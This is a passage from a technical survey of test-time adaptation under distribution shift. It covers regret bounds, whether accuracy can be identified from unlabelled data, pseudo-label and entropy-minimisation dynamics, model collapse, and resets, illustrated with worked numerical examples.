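| Learning rate | Excess risk from lag | Excess risk from noise | Total |
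|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 1.49 |

If the drift were ten times slower, the best total would fall only to about 0.09, because the error scales as d^(2/3). Cutler and colleagues recommend starting with a larger learning rate and reducing it in stages to the best constant value, instead of letting it fall towards zero as one would after a single shift.

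At a learning rate of 0.19 with normally distributed noise, the excess risk is above 1 on about 12% of steps. The segment-based theorem gives no useful bound for the same stream. If the optimum moves back and forth between 0 and 10, gradients reach at least 10, Λ is at least 20, and a target of ε = 1 requires Δ below 0.05. Segments last about three steps, while the recovery time guaranteed by the single-shift theorem is thousands of steps.

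### Regret bounds without labels

An operator rarely knows how fast the data drift or when they will shift. In *Test-time Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments via Adaptive Representation Alignment*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues therefore run several copies of the feature extractor, each restarting after a different number of steps. The restart intervals grow in powers of two, so some copies rely on recent data and others on a long history. A second algorithm weights the copies by their recent losses. For convex models and losses, the regret is at most of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the loss function.

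That loss is a proxy that measures the mismatch between the mean and covariance of the current features and those of the training data. The theorem therefore shows that the method tracks the proxy well, but a guarantee about classification errors would also require the proxy to be aligned with the classification loss.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound of the same order for the task loss itself. It assumes pure label shift, meaning that only the class proportions change. The task loss is then the average of the per-class losses, weighted by the current proportions. Stored labelled data provide the per-class losses, and the unlabelled stream provides the proportions.

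Suppose the original classifier recognises 90% of class A and mistakes 20% of class B for A. If it now assigns 55% of inputs to A, the true share a of class A satisfies 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.55, so a is 0.5. The resulting estimate of the task loss is unbiased if there is enough stored data and the classifier's error rates allow this equation to be solved. The algorithm can then follow the gradient of that estimate instead of a proxy, which avoids alignment bias. If the classes also change in appearance, the stored per-class losses no longer apply and the estimate becomes biased.

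## What unlabelled data cannot reveal, however much there is

In the bounds so far, more data always brought a model closer to its proxy optimum. But some properties of the new data can't be determined from the inputs, even by an operator who knows the input distribution exactly. Two situations can have the same input distribution and differ only in their labels, and an update that helps in one can harm in the other. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the full distribution of the observable data determines it.

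Suppose that a model diagnoses an illness from scans by checking for a shadow. In the training data half the people are ill, and 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a shadow. The model reports illness whenever it finds one, and it is wrong 20% of the time. At a new clinic, 87% of scans show a shadow. Perhaps doctors send people there because of symptoms, so that 95% of the patients are ill but shadows are as common as before within each group. This is label shift. Or perhaps doctors send people there because an earlier scan showed a shadow. Someone with a shadow is then still ill with probability 75%, and someone without one with probability 12.5%, which is covariate shift. The operator is considering an update that makes the model report illness for everyone. The error rates are:

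| Reason for referral | Model unchanged | Illness reported for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 11% | 5% |
| Earlier scan | 23% | 33% |

Another million unlabelled scans would only confirm the 87%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, asked when we can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. They assume we know the full distributions of the labelled training data and of the new inputs. If the classifier can be any function, its accuracy is identifiable exactly when these distributions, together with assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible P(y | x) for the new data.

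One direction is immediate, since a known P(y | x) gives the error of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two candidates, P and P′, both remain possible for a problem with labels 0 and 1. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under P than under P′, and 1 wherever it is less likely. Each of these answers is wrong more often under P than under P′, so the classifier has two possible error rates, and the data cannot be used to determine which is correct.

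No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. From the same scans at the clinic, a method designed for label shift would estimate the error at 11%, and one designed for covariate shift at 23%. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that the two estimates differ for every classifier. A sign error in their algebra makes this claim too strong. If the classes were equally common in training and the threshold lies midway between the curves, the estimates agree. The general result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the estimates differ.

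Unlabelled data can be enough to adapt a model if we make assumptions about the shift. Under covariate shift, one can reweight each labelled training example by how much more common its input has become, provided that every new input could also have occurred in training. Under label shift, the weights depend on the class, and one can estimate the new class proportions from the inputs, as in the method of Bai and colleagues. At the clinic, this works because shadows are more common in one class than in the other. With more classes, the classes' input distributions have to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) uses the same requirement in a model where each class's input distribution may also change, but only by a factor that is common to all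 classes and belongs to a specified set of functions.

The clinic's scans are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift, so choosing between them requires other information, for instance from the doctors. Even a correct assumption may not be enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that learning can fail under covariate shift if the old and new inputs are too dissimilar, even when some available classifier does well on both. It also constructs pairs of tasks that cannot be told apart without new labels, where reweighting the training data greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

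Such pairs may be contrived and typical tasks easier, so Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, average over a probability distribution of tasks instead of taking the worst one. Under covariate shift, unlimited data reveal the correct label of every input that occurs in training, but the labels of other inputs may remain uncertain. They prove that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on any learner's average error. If 30% of the new inputs lie outside the training data and each of two labels is equally likely for those inputs, every learner errs on at least 15% of all new inputs on average. Prior knowledge that makes one label more likely lowers this figure.

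Accuracy estimates can be very good when the shift is mild, but the operator sees only the estimate, not how far off it is. Garg and colleagues' method picks a confidence threshold so that, on labelled data like the training data, the share of examples below it equals the error rate. The estimated error on new data is the share of inputs below the same threshold. For one network, on re-collected versions of ImageNet and similar natural shifts, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On Nonliving-26, a benchmark whose new images come from subgroups absent from training, it was off by 18.3 points.

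The proxy's value is an even weaker guide to accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, five times on the same type of blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. Entropy did not separate the good runs from the bad ones, though other unlabelled evidence might have.

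### Choosing whether to adapt

An operator may need to know only whether adapting a model would help, not how accurate it is. Jhawar and Wang (2026) study this narrower question in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* In their setup, a selector uses unlabelled evidence to pick one action from a fixed list, which includes keeping the original model. The best action is the one with the lowest expected error on fresh data.

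Their first theorem concerns two equally likely worlds that produce the same distribution of evidence but have different best actions. Averaged over the two worlds, every selector picks a wrong action with probability at least one half. If a wrong action always adds at least Δ to the error, the average added error, or regret, is at least Δ/2.

The theorem comes with an example in which an input takes one of three values, with probabilities 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 in both worlds. The original model assigns them the labels 1, 0 and 0, and the adapted model assigns 0, 1 and 0. The probability that the true label is 1 differs between the worlds. It is 0.25, 0.675 and 0.1875 for the three inputs in world A, and 0.75, 0.315 and 0.0625 in world B. In world A, the original model is wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.675 + 0.30 × 0.1875 = 0.5625. The other risks follow in the same way:

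| | Keep the model | Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.5625 | 0.2500 |
| World B | 0.2100 | 0.5275 |

Let r be the probability that the selector chooses to adapt. Since r depends only on the evidence, it is the same in both worlds. The selector is right with probability r in world A and 1 − r in world B, so its average probability of being right is one half. More actions to choose from cannot raise this average. The smaller of the two penalties for a wrong choice is 0.3125, so no selector can bring its average regret below about 0.156.

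If the evidence differs slightly between the worlds, the bound weakens to ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence in the two worlds. This is Le Cam's two-point argument from the minimax bound, applied to a choice of action.

Jhawar and Wang also show when the evidence does settle the choice. A choice without regret exists if and only if at least one action is among the best in every world that could have produced the evidence. This can hold even when the accuracy is not identifiable. If 69% of the clinic's scans had shown a shadow, instead of 87%, the unchanged model would have an error of 17% under label shift and 21% under covariate shift, while reporting illness for everyone would give 35% and 44%. The operator could not tell how accurate the model is but should leave it unchanged in both cases.

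That conclusion depends on which shifts are considered possible. If the labels could change in any way, hardly any evidence can determine which shift occurred, so every positive result assumes some restriction on the possible shifts.

### When recentring a threshold helps

Jhawar and Wang exactly analyse a simple model in which an operator can either keep a classifier's original threshold or recentre it on the mean of n unlabelled inputs. The model has two equally common classes, whose inputs are normally distributed with means −m and +m and standard deviation σ. The original threshold is zero. A shift then moves all inputs by s, so the ideal threshold moves to s.

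Keeping the threshold gives an error rate of

½[Φ(−(m + s)/σ) + Φ((s − m)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This grows steadily with the size of the shift. Recentring removes the shift but adds the random error of the mean, so its error rate depends on n and not on s. The two error rates are therefore equal at exactly one positive value of s. Below it the operator should keep the threshold, and above it recentre.

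For large n, this critical value follows from a short calculation. Near the ideal threshold, the error rate rises with the square of the displacement. Keeping the threshold leaves a displacement of s. Recentring leaves a random displacement whose average square is (m² + σ²)/n, the variance of the mean. Recentring therefore helps when

|s| > √(m² + σ²)/√n, approximately.

The m² is there because a small batch rarely contains equal numbers of each class. With m = 2, a batch of 12 positive and 8 negative inputs shifts the mean by 0.4 even if nothing has changed. For m = 2 and σ = 1, the exact formulas give:

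| Shift s | Error with the original threshold | Inputs needed for recentring to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | Recentring never helps |
| 0.25 | 2.6% | About 80 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | About 20 |
| 1 | 8.0% | About 5 |

An operator who doesn't know s has to estimate it from the same inputs, and the uncertainty in that estimate is about as large as the critical value itself. Near the critical value, the choice is therefore close to a guess, but a wrong guess does little harm. More inputs reduce both the uncertainty and the harm.

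### The same mean from different class proportions

More inputs do not help if the mean has moved for another reason. Suppose that the two bell curves stay where they were, but 62.5% of the inputs now belong to the positive class. With m = 2, the overall mean is 0.625 × 2 − 0.375 × 2 = 0.5, the same as after a shift of 0.5 with equal classes. Recentring therefore raises the threshold to 0.5. But the best threshold is now lower than before, at (σ²/(2m)) × log(0.375/0.625), or about −0.13, because positive inputs have become more common and the classifier should label more of the ambiguous inputs positive.

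With unlimited data, so that the mean is exactly 0.5, the error rates are:

| Cause of the new mean | Keep the threshold at 0 | Recentre to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs moved by 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 62.5% of inputs are positive | 2.3% | 4.4% |

A selector that uses only the mean of the inputs cannot choose correctly in both cases. One that also uses the variance could tell them apart with enough data, as long as σ has not changed as well, because the variance is 5 if all the inputs moved and 4.75 if the proportions changed. In the example with three input values, however, the two worlds have identical input distributions.

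Image classifiers show the same problem. Many methods re-estimate the means and variances in a network's normalisation layers from the test images, which is a form of recentring. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) tested this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from fewer classes. With a single class, accuracy fell below 50%. Leaving the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unchanged kept accuracy high. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports occasional catastrophic failures when class proportions change, and finds later layers more sensitive than earlier ones.

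Recentring can help even when the classes are unbalanced. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average of the test images' features just before a network's final layer. Its theoretical justification assumes balanced classes, yet when the average was computed from images of a single ImageNet class, accuracy on the other 999 classes still improved. This is probably because the features have hundreds of dimensions, so the offset of one class may have little effect on the boundaries between most others. In one dimension, an error in the mean always moves the boundary between the classes. The one-dimensional model therefore shows that recentring can fail, but not how often it does.

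### The same images in a different order

Jhawar and Wang also tested selectors on real images. The five possible actions were keeping the model unchanged, re-estimating its normalisation statistics, and adapting it with *Tent*, DeYO or ROID. They ran every action in every test condition and used the labels afterwards to find the best one.

One experiment on CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images, covered 675 conditions, combining 15 corruptions, three levels of severity, five kinds of data stream and three random seeds. Keeping the model unchanged was best in 339 conditions, and adapting it with ROID was best in 277. In 270 pairs of conditions, the images were the same but arrived in random order in one stream and in a correlated order in the other. The best action differed between the two streams in 157 of these pairs. Order matters because the methods update on one batch at a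 time. If images of the same class arrive together, each batch has skewed class proportions even when the stream as a whole does not.

A second study used DomainNet-126, a dataset of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. The study had 90 conditions of 2,000 images each, based on six changes of style, such as photographs to sketches. The best action differed within 33 of 36 pairs.

The selectors learned from some conditions to predict the best action in others, with corruptions or changes of style they had not seen. Some received only summary statistics that ignore the order of the images, as does MORPHEUS, an existing selector. Others also received statistics on how the original model's outputs changed along the stream. The table gives the average regret in percentage points:

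| Basis for the choice | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the model | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| MORPHEUS, using entropy | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| MORPHEUS, using the geometry of features | 1.17 | – |
| Statistics that ignore order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Statistics that include order | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet-126, selectors did as well with eleven numbers describing the stream as with the full set of 2,990, and a simple linear model using those eleven had a regret of only 0.06 points. This suggests that the missing information mattered more than how sophisticated the selector was. But the task was also easy, because keeping the model was best in all 36 correlated streams and ROID was best in most of the others, so a selector needed to do little more than recognise a correlated stream.

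The researchers built these conditions so that order would matter. When they randomised the streams on CIFAR-100-C, the advantage of using order disappeared, and MORPHEUS had a regret of 0.21 points against 0.34 for the selector that used order. They also used mainly one family of models. More importantly, the order of the images is unlabelled information, which the weaker selectors discarded. The experiments therefore show that discarding unlabelled evidence can make selection worse, but they don't demonstrate the stricter limit, in which no unlabelled evidence would help.

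### Why more steps do not help, and what alignment assumes

The two worlds in the minimax lower bound had different input distributions, so we could tell them apart with enough batches. If both worlds have the same input distribution, no number of unlabelled batches provides evidence about which world they came from.

The recovery guarantees of Zhou and colleagues do not contradict this, because their alignment condition depends on the labels. The proxy gradient depends only on the inputs, so two worlds with the same inputs have the same proxy gradient everywhere and the same proxy optimum θ\*. If the proxy is perfectly aligned in both worlds, the task gradient is zero at θ\* in both, so under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition θ\* minimises the task loss in both. Perfect alignment therefore excludes worlds that require opposite updates. With a positive alignment bias, the worlds can have different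 optima, but the earlier limit on R − ℓ_min applies in both.

In the threshold model, recentring amounts to minimising the proxy ½(t − x)² over the threshold t. When the inputs have a mean of 0.5, the proxy's expected gradient at t = 0 is −0.5, whether all inputs moved or the class proportions changed. The gradient of the error rate at the same point is −0.056 if all inputs moved and +0.013 if the class proportions changed, so its inner product with the proxy gradient is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Assuming perfect alignment therefore means assuming that the class proportions did not change, and the proxy gradients cannot be used to check this.

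Labels provide a check, and a few are often enough. In Jhawar and Wang's two worlds with three input values, a standard bound shows that 46 randomly chosen labelled examples identify the world with an error probability below 1%. Harder questions require more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which should contain the right one with, say, 90% probability for every class. Under an unrestricted shift, even unlimited unlabelled inputs do not determine how large these sets must be, so a method without labels must return needlessly large sets in some situations. With ten classes and a confidence of 90%, Han and colleagues' method needs at least 51 labelled examples per class before it can reliably exclude any labels from the sets. Halving the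 tolerated error in its thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labelled examples it needs.

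## Solvable models of learning from the model's own predictions

The general theorems assume that the proxy is aligned with the task. If the data follow a simple enough model, we can calculate the result of learning from pseudo-labels rather than assume this alignment.

### Two classes in many dimensions

Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, study a classifier for two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs of class y follow a normal distribution around ym, with variance σ² in every direction. The classifier has a vector of weights w, computes a score h = w·x for each input x, and predicts the sign of h. Its error rate is

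Φ(−(‖m‖/σ) × cos(angle between w and m))

so only the direction of w matters, and the best direction is that of m. The squared sine of the angle, or squared misdirection, is 0 for the best classifier and 0.5 at 45 degrees.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) proves that, in this model, a classifier built from pseudo-labelled inputs can point closer to m than the classifier that supplied the labels. With ‖m‖ = σ = 1 and unlimited inputs, multiplying each input by its pseudo-label and averaging the results reduces the classifier's angle to m from 45 to 25 degrees.

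### Conjugate pseudo-labels

A hard pseudo-label is the predicted class, sign(h). Wang and Wibisono compare it with the conjugate pseudo-label, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2022 for losses of the form f(h) − yh. Apart from a constant, the square loss ½(y − h)² has this form with f(h) = ½h².

If the label y were known, the loss would be lowest at the score where f′(h) = y. The conjugate pseudo-label reverses this. It treats the current score as if it were already the best one, and infers the label from it:

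ŷ = f′(h), which gives the proxy ψ = f(h) − h f′(h)

The gradient has to include the change in ŷ, because if ŷ were held fixed, the gradient would be f′(h) − ŷ, which is always zero.

For the square loss, ŷ = h and the proxy is −½h². For the logistic loss, f(h) = log cosh h and ŷ = tanh h, which is the predicted probability of class +1 minus that of class −1. The proxy then equals the prediction entropy minus a constant, so *Tent* in effect uses conjugate pseudo-labels. The exponential loss needs a slightly extended definition. The proxies and the results are:

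| Loss | Proxy with hard labels | Proxy with conjugate labels | Proved behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ½(sign(h) − h)² | −½h² | Hard labels can stall (without noise), conjugate labels converge exponentially |
| Logistic | log cosh h − \|h\| | log cosh h − h tanh h | Both converge logarithmically (without noise) |
| Exponential | e^(−\|h\|) | 1/cosh h | Both converge logarithmically (without noise) |

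### Conjugate labels under the square loss

One step on the proxy −½(w·x)² adds η(w·x)x to w. With an infinite batch, the matrix xxᵀ averages to mmᵀ + σ²I, whatever the labels are, since x and −x give the same matrix. Each step therefore multiplies w by a fixed matrix:

w ← [I + η(mmᵀ + σ²I)] w

Each step multiplies the part of w along m by 1 + η(‖m‖² + σ²) and the part perpendicular to m by only 1 + ησ². The ratio of the parallel part to the perpendicular part therefore grows by a constant factor per step, so the error in w's direction shrinks exponentially.

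With ‖m‖ = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the two factors are 1.2 and 1.1. The two parts are equal at a 45-degree start, so their ratio after t steps is (1.2/1.1)ᵗ. The squared misdirection is 1/(1 + ratio²), which falls to 1% after 27 steps. The error rate falls from 24.0% to 16.0% over those steps, compared with a best possible rate of 15.9%.

If the classifier starts at 135 degrees, its part along m is negative, and multiplying that part by 1.2 makes it more negative. The classifier converges to −m, which reverses every label, and its error rate rises from 76.0% to 84.1%. No amount of unlabelled data could prevent this, because swapping the two labels leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Wang and Wibisono therefore assume that the initial model does better than guessing.

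Repeatedly multiplying by such a matrix is the power method, a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. That direction is m only because the noise is equally strong in all directions.

### Hard labels under the square loss

The negative result for hard labels concerns data without noise, where every input is m or −m. Updates can then change only the part of w along m. Repeated updates bring each input's score to +1 or −1 but leave the part of w perpendicular to m unchanged. Suppose ‖m‖ = 1, the learning rate is below 1, and the first coordinate of w is the part along m. A classifier that starts at w = (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 0.5), which is 27 degrees from m. One that starts at (2, 2) ends at (1, 2), at a larger angle to m than before.

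Without noise, stalling in the wrong direction causes no errors, because every classifier on the right side of m already labels all inputs correctly. With noise, hard labels do not stall in the same way. The perpendicular part of w then scatters the scores around ±1, which the square loss penalises, so the updates shrink it. For ‖m‖ = σ = 1, η = 0.1 and infinite batches, the average update has no resting point on the right side of m other than the direction of m itself. Near that direction, the ratio of the part of w along m to the perpendicular part grows by 1.7% per step with hard labels, compared with 9.1% with conjugate labels. In this example, both kinds of pseudo-label lead to the direction of m, but hard labels take more steps.

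### Logarithmic rates

Under the logistic and exponential losses, the proxy flattens out as scores grow. For the exponential loss with hard labels, no noise and ‖m‖ = 1, the part a of w along m changes by

a ← a + ηe^(−a)

while the perpendicular part stays fixed. Each increase makes the next one smaller, and a grows roughly as log(ηt). From w = (1, 1) with η = 0.1, reducing the squared misdirection to 1% takes about 209,000 steps. From w = (0.1, 0.1), which makes exactly the same predictions, it takes 16. The initial confidence of a classifier can therefore matter more than its initial accuracy for how fast it adapts. The square-loss proxy with conjugate labels needs 25 steps from either start.

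Wang and Wibisono also ran simulations with noise, starting from an error rate of 20% when the lowest possible was 10%. Conjugate labels did better than hard labels under both losses. For each method, they tried eleven learning rates and reported the best result, which an operator without labels could not identify. The theory also suggests that the advantage of conjugate labels is modest, because for large scores the conjugate version of the exponential proxy is only about twice as steep as the hard version.

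### A threshold that runs away

None of these classifiers can collapse into predicting one class for every input, because the boundary h = 0 passes through the centre of the data and half of the inputs always lie on each side. Collapse becomes possible when the classifier has a threshold that can move.

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) gives an example with a single input feature, class means of −1 and +1, and a variance of 1. The classifier starts with the best possible threshold, 0, and the data have not shifted. Minimising entropy still moves the threshold so far that the classifier predicts −1 for every input.

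The calculation is short if the classifier gives class +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − t))), which is exactly right when the threshold t is 0:

| Threshold t | Average entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.315 | 26.1% |
| 2 | 0.204 | 42.1% |
| 3 | 0.090 | 48.9% |

Entropy is highest for inputs close to the threshold. The classes are so close together that inputs are most common around the midpoint between them, so any other threshold has fewer inputs near it. Lee's case for pseudo-labels instead assumed that the boundary runs through a region with few inputs. That would be true if the class means were −3 and +3, and minimising entropy would then correct a small displacement of the threshold.

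When Bar and colleagues shifted all inputs by 1, entropy minimisation collapsed again. The best threshold was then 1, but the average entropy also peaked there. The threshold started at 0, so even the first step moved it further from 1.

*CAMA* (2026) proves a related result for any number of classes. If every input in a batch has the same most likely class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−H), where H is the average entropy. This bound is 61% at H = 0.5 and 90% at H = 0.1. A gradient step on the scores does not change which class is most likely, so lowering the entropy makes the shared prediction more certain. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts by which networks lower entropy. They can make all scores larger, which alone does not change any prediction, or push all inputs towards one dominant class, which destroys the classifier.

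### Matching entropy instead of minimising it

Bar and colleagues propose making the entropies on new data resemble those on training data, which gives adaptation a natural stopping point. Their method, POEM, records the entropies of the original model's predictions on unlabelled inputs like the training data. During use, it converts the entropy of each new prediction into its percentile u among the recorded entropies. If nothing has changed, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

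To detect a change, POEM makes imaginary bets. Before each input it picks a stake β between −2 and 2, based on past percentiles, and then multiplies its imaginary capital by 1 + β(u − ½). The capital is unlikely to grow much unless the percentiles are uneven. The same stake determines a target percentile,

u − ½βu(1 − u)

and the update moves the entropy of the prediction towards the entropy at that percentile. When recent entropies have been too high, β is positive. With β = 1, a prediction at the 80th percentile gets the 72nd as its target. When entropies have been too low, β is negative and the update makes the model less confident.

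Bar and colleagues tested a version that also skips uncertain predictions and gives more weight to confident ones. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, it raised a vision transformer's average accuracy at the highest severity from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best of four earlier methods. For a second network, the lead over that method was only 0.3 percentage points, and on long streams POEM performed about as well as strong earlier methods.

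Matching entropies cannot identify the right labels, since a classifier and its exact reverse have the same entropies. It can also push the model to be too confident when the new images are harder to tell apart. Bar and colleagues warn that a change in class proportions could trigger unnecessary adaptation, and they leave open when matching entropies is provably better than minimising them.

### Mistakes that move the class means

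A model can collapse in a second way, through its estimates of each class. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) analyse a classifier that stores an estimated mean and variance for each of two classes, 0 and 1. It assigns each input to the class whose bell curve fits it better, then moves that class's estimates slightly towards the inputs just assigned to it. To imitate a difficult data stream, they change some correct pseudo-labels from 1 to 0.

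Let D be the distance between the true class means, d the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1, and f the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. If the mislabelled inputs are typical of their class, the inputs labelled 0 have an average that lies (1 − f)D away from the mean of class 1. The estimate moves towards this average, so it approaches class 1 whenever

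f > 1 − d/D

This is the collapse condition of Hoang and colleagues, and it has to hold for long enough. At the start d = D, so any mislabelling satisfies it. But if f stays at 10%, the estimated mean of class 0 moves only a tenth of the way to class 1 and stops. For a full collapse, f has to keep rising. It can, because as the mean of class 0 shifts toward class 1, the model assigns more class 1 inputs to class 0, until it assigns all the data to class 0.

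The simulation used true means of 0 and 2, variances of 1, and 6,000 inputs arriving in batches of 10. The classifier collapsed when 10% of the correct positive labels were flipped at each step. Without flips it remained accurate, even though it still mislabelled inputs near the boundary, which are not typical of their class. With the boundary halfway between the means, inputs labelled 0 average −0.17, which pulls the estimate away from class 1, whereas the formula predicts +0.32. The model therefore explains how errors can reinforce one another after something else has caused enough of them, but not how likely a real stream is to cause that many.

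Their remedy, PeTTA, measures how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from those in the training data. The further they have moved, the smaller the updates become and the harder a penalty pulls the parameters back towards the original model. Another term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. Between the first and twentieth passes through the same ImageNet-C corruptions, PeTTA's error fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, while the error of RoTTA, the method it builds on, rose from 68.3% to 99.6%. Adjusting the updates and penalty was necessary, as was the extra term. The average error was 92.9% with a penalty of fixed strength, 68.1% with the extra term alone, and 60.5% with the full method. PeTTA needs stored statistics from the training data, and Hoang and colleagues do not claim that it rules out the accumulation of errors.

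In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) adjust the pseudo-labels directly. They observed that as a model deteriorates, fewer classes appear regularly among its pseudo-labels, which an operator can see without true labels. Their method, SCALAR, keeps a window of recent predictions, rescales them until each class has the same total probability, and trains on the result. On streams dominated by a few classes, SCALAR cut the average error from 86.8% to 48.1% when adaptation was fast; without it, two of three runs collapsed. When adaptation was slow and the original method was already stable, SCALAR raised the error from 47.5% to 49.1%. Its assumption of equal class totals is false on such streams, and its benefit outweighs the harm only when collapse is a real danger.

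### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a two-dimensional example in which entropy minimisation can first help and then harm. One class lies to the left of the origin and the other to the right. The shift rotates the data by 20 degrees and adds noise that is strongest nearly at right angles to the line joining the classes. The classifier first normalises each coordinate, and adaptation may change only the coordinates' scales. When the added noise had a variance of 4 in its strongest direction, accuracy rose and stayed high. When the variance was 25, accuracy rose and then collapsed, because the classifier could make more confident predictions by relying on the noise.

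The square-loss proxy with conjugate labels makes it possible to follow this mechanism by hand. Let m = (1, 0), and give the noise a variance of 0.5 along m, 1.5 across it and a covariance of 0.5, so that the noise is tilted. The matrix mmᵀ + σ²I from before becomes

[1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5]

which stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The best classifier points along (3, −1). Suppose that the original model has w = (1, −0.9), and again let η = 0.1. The proxy loss falls at every step, but the error rate does not:

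| Steps | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 10.4% |
| 20 | 5.6% |
| 26 | 4.2% |
| 40 | 14.1% |
| 60 | 25.5% |
| 100 | 28.1% |

The weights turn steadily from their starting direction towards (1, 1), the direction in which the inputs vary most. The best direction happens to lie between the two.

Press and colleagues recommend resetting the model to its original parameters at regular intervals. In the example above, a reset every 39 steps would keep the error rate at or below 13.4%. Their version, RDumb, resets every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Resets sacrifice little accuracy because the underlying method adapts quickly. On the corruptions they used for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen.

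RDumb's accuracy averaged 37.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 20.5% for the unadapted model and 35.5% for EATA, which penalises changes to the parameters. The reset interval made little difference in RDumb's tuning experiments, where accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. The interval matters more for other methods. With fixed intervals, the method of Lim and colleagues had average accuracies from 7.7% to 35.9%, depending on the interval. It reached 38.3% when they reset only some of the model's layers, and only when the model seemed close to collapse.

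Press and colleagues found that the adapted weights keep growing in both the toy model and a real network. In the real network, however, this growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring the size of the weights would not have warned of the collapse in time.

### Alignment that fails along the way

The recovery guarantees of Zhou and colleagues apply only near the starting model, and only if the proxy has a minimum there. The proxy −½h² has no minimum. In the 27 steps of the first example, w also grows to about 98 times its initial length, which takes it outside any reasonable neighbourhood of the starting model. This growth is harmless in that example because the predictions depend only on the direction of w.

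In the example with tilted noise, the inner product of the proxy gradient and the gradient of the error rate is positive for the first 26 steps and negative afterwards. Measuring alignment at the starting model, even with labels, would have supported adaptation but would not have shown that it should later stop. The alignment condition would hold along the whole path if the alignment bias ζ were large enough, but only because a ζ that large allows the later steps to increase the error rate.

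Among weight vectors of a given length, those along (1, 1) have the lowest proxy loss, and their error rate is 28.2%. If recovery is measured against that direction, the model again counts as fully recovered, so the operator needs to limit the number of steps to avoid the damage.

That limit is hard to set in advance. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) found the same two phases in image classifiers. At first, the features of the test images gathered around the averages of the corresponding training classes, and accuracy rose. Later, the clusters stayed compact but drifted away from those averages, and accuracy fell. The number of steps before accuracy began to fall varied across datasets.

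## A comparison case: how many examples and steps are needed when true labels are available

Some of the failures so far came from the proxy and others from too little data. Adapting with true labels isolates the second cause, because the algorithm follows the gradient of the task loss itself, computed on a small sample. The alignment strength α is then 1 and the alignment bias ζ is 0, which leaves only sampling error. This error shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows, whereas the error from a misaligned proxy does not.

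This situation is common with language models because users often put a few solved examples in the prompt before their question. With in-context learning, the model answers from these examples without changing its parameters. Test-time training also updates the parameters on the examples before the model answers.

### One update on labelled examples

*Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of a single update on a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Each task is an unknown vector β with d entries. The inputs x are standard normal vectors with noiseless labels y = x·β. The model computes u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from n labelled examples in the prompt, then predicts x·(Wu) for a new input x, where the d × d matrix W contains the model's parameters.

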